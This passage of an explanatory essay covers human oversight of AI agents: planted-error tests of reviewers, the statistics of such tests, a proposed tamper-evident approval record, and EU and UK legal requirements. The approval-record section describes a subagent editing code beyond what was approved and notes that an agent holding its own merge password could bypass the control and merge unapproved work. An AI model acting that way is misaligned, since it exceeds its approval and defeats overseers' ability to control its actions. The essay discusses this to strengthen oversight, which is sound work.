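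Developers who feared a bad score could do the same by sending back any change that looked slightly unusual. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling staff that it plants errors, without saying when, and by using the results to improve the review process rather than punish individuals. Planted errors also can't replace independent checks of real work. Buser and colleagues warn that officers who see threats only through projection may assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it added no threat image.

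### How many planted errors are enough?

If reviewers catch a share *c* of *n* planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *n*).

Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused 143 dangerous commands, a refusal rate of 13.6% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. A team that catches 10 out of 20 planted errors has a margin of about 22 points. Its true catch rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%, so it still doesn't know whether its reviewers catch most errors.

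The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, because it gives a margin of zero. Instead, one can find the miss rate at which a perfect score becomes very unlikely. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of catching 30 in a row. So even after 30 catches without a miss, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%.

Comparing catch rates takes more data. An organisation needs about 95 planted errors in each part of a session to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% early on to 40% later. These calculations assume that every result is independent, but each person's results tend to resemble one another. A hundred results from five developers therefore give less information about a large department than a hundred from 50 developers.

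Judging individuals is harder still. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. With about 100 projected threats per officer, reliability was 0.7, which is considered enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the person, such as compulsory training. Reaching 0.8 took 159 to 324 threats per officer, depending on the half-year, with more needed when average scores were high because the officers then differed less.

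The reliability of a longer test follows the Spearman–Brown formula:

*r*₂ = *k* × *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*₁),

where *r*₁ is the current reliability and *k* is how many times longer the new test is. Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 raises it to about 0.82. The airport results followed this formula closely, but the number of planted errors needed for software review could be quite different.

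Suppose each developer reviews 20 sets of changes a day and the organisation plants an error in one of every 50 sets. One developer would take 250 working days, about a year, to review 100 sets with planted errors. A team of ten would take 25 days. At ten minutes each, those 100 reviews would take about 17 hours of staff time, plus the time to prepare realistic errors. It is therefore practical for most teams to measure their overall catch rate, but not to rank individual developers.

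### What an approval record has to hold

A planted-error test measures how well people review in general. If an agent deletes the wrong database, the organisation also needs to know what the approver was shown. A log entry of "Alice approved" doesn't record which version she approved or what evidence she had.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review record that stores the decision, the evidence displayed, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the time, and the version of the approval policy in force. The record also includes a hash of the approved work, which is a short code, computed from the work's contents, that changes if anyone alters them.

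The design makes this record a condition of acting. A separate program holds the password for an irreversible action, such as merging code into the main version of a product, and it uses the password only if four conditions hold:

- The workflow passed through the required kind of approval on the path it actually took.
- The decision was made under the policy and the set of earlier records fixed when the process began.
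- The work about to be released is exactly the work that the reviewer approved.
- If the workflow reused an earlier approval or applied an automatic rule, it met the policy's conditions for doing so and created a new record.

Suppose a developer approves repairs to 12 route handlers and a subagent then edits a thirteenth. The hash of the final code no longer matches the hash of the approved code, so the program that controls merging blocks the merge. But if the agent has its own copy of the merge password, as it often could in current coding tools, it could bypass the program and merge the code itself.

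The evidence that the design works is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. Where the finished work had been saved, the reconstructed hashes always matched. The software's check for missing approvals made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflow plans. But the researchers did not use the system in a live workflow or compare it with existing approval tools, and the past cases contained no proof of reviewers' credentials.

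The reconstruction did show how a detailed record can expose a bad shortcut. One rule let short, apparently low-risk translations skip human review. In about 63% of the extra cases it let through, its decision differed from the one a person had made. The records showed that the rule caused these disagreements, although a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the translation was wrong.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that a valid record doesn't establish that the decision was correct. It also doesn't prove that the reviewer read the evidence. But the record lets an organisation give the same evidence to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decision. If the second reviewer often finds serious errors in approved work, the original reviews were probably poor.

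### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

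These requirements cover much of what Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight, particularly causal power and epistemic access. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and awareness of automation bias doesn't reliably prevent it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

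The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law regulates. Systems on the market before then generally fall under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. A workflow that repairs a website's route handlers is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants usually is.

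Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts some of these decisions. It covers those based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. An organisation might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every decision unread. The Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, ruled this out in the draft of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Privacy International's *Submission on profiling guidance* (2017) quotes with approval the draft's statement that Article 22 cannot be avoided "by fabricating human involvement". IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* explains that meaningful oversight has to come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision".

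A person affected by an automated decision may also have the right to ask for human intervention. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes European guidance that the reviewer must make a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the affected person has added. The ICO considers the conditions for meaningful intervention similar to those for meaningful human involvement in the original decision.

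A hiring workflow might use 100 subagents to assess one job application each and an orchestrator to recommend whom to reject. A recruiter who sees only the recommendations may have the authority to change them but lacks the information to know when to do so. For the review to be meaningful, the employer would have to give the recruiter the applications and enough time to read them. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers and found that they often relied on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

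### Who takes the blame

Rules that require a human reviewer can make things worse if the reviewer can't do the job. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system may take the blame for its failure despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that a human operator who takes the blame can similarly protect the technology and its makers.

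Ben Green extends the criticism to government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argues that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. The policies can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift responsibility from the officials who chose it to the employees who operate it.

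In Anthropic's experiment, 910 people approved a clearly dangerous command. If the commands had been real, each approval log would have named a person who had apparently accepted the risk, even though their employer might have given them hundreds of prompts and little time. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a high-risk system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. A better approval record could protect a reviewer by showing that the prompt left out relevant evidence, but it could also be used to blame a reviewer who had the evidence and no time to read it.

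There are still good reasons to keep the rules. Reviewers catch some errors, and they may know things that an automatic check cannot detect, such as what the user meant by a request. A legal duty also gives reviewers grounds to demand a working stop control, better information and more time. Without that duty, a company could remove the human reviewer, and the people its system affects would have nobody with the power to correct a mistake.

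Green argues that, instead of simply removing people, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show that the planned oversight works before relying on it. *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from the World Economic Forum, similarly calls for rules that require proof that a reviewer can override the system, not just that a reviewer is present. Planted-error tests could provide some of this evidence, and they would put the burden on the organisation that designed the review. A company whose staff caught 14% of planted dangers could not reasonably call their approval a safeguard, or blame an individual employee for approving a real danger.
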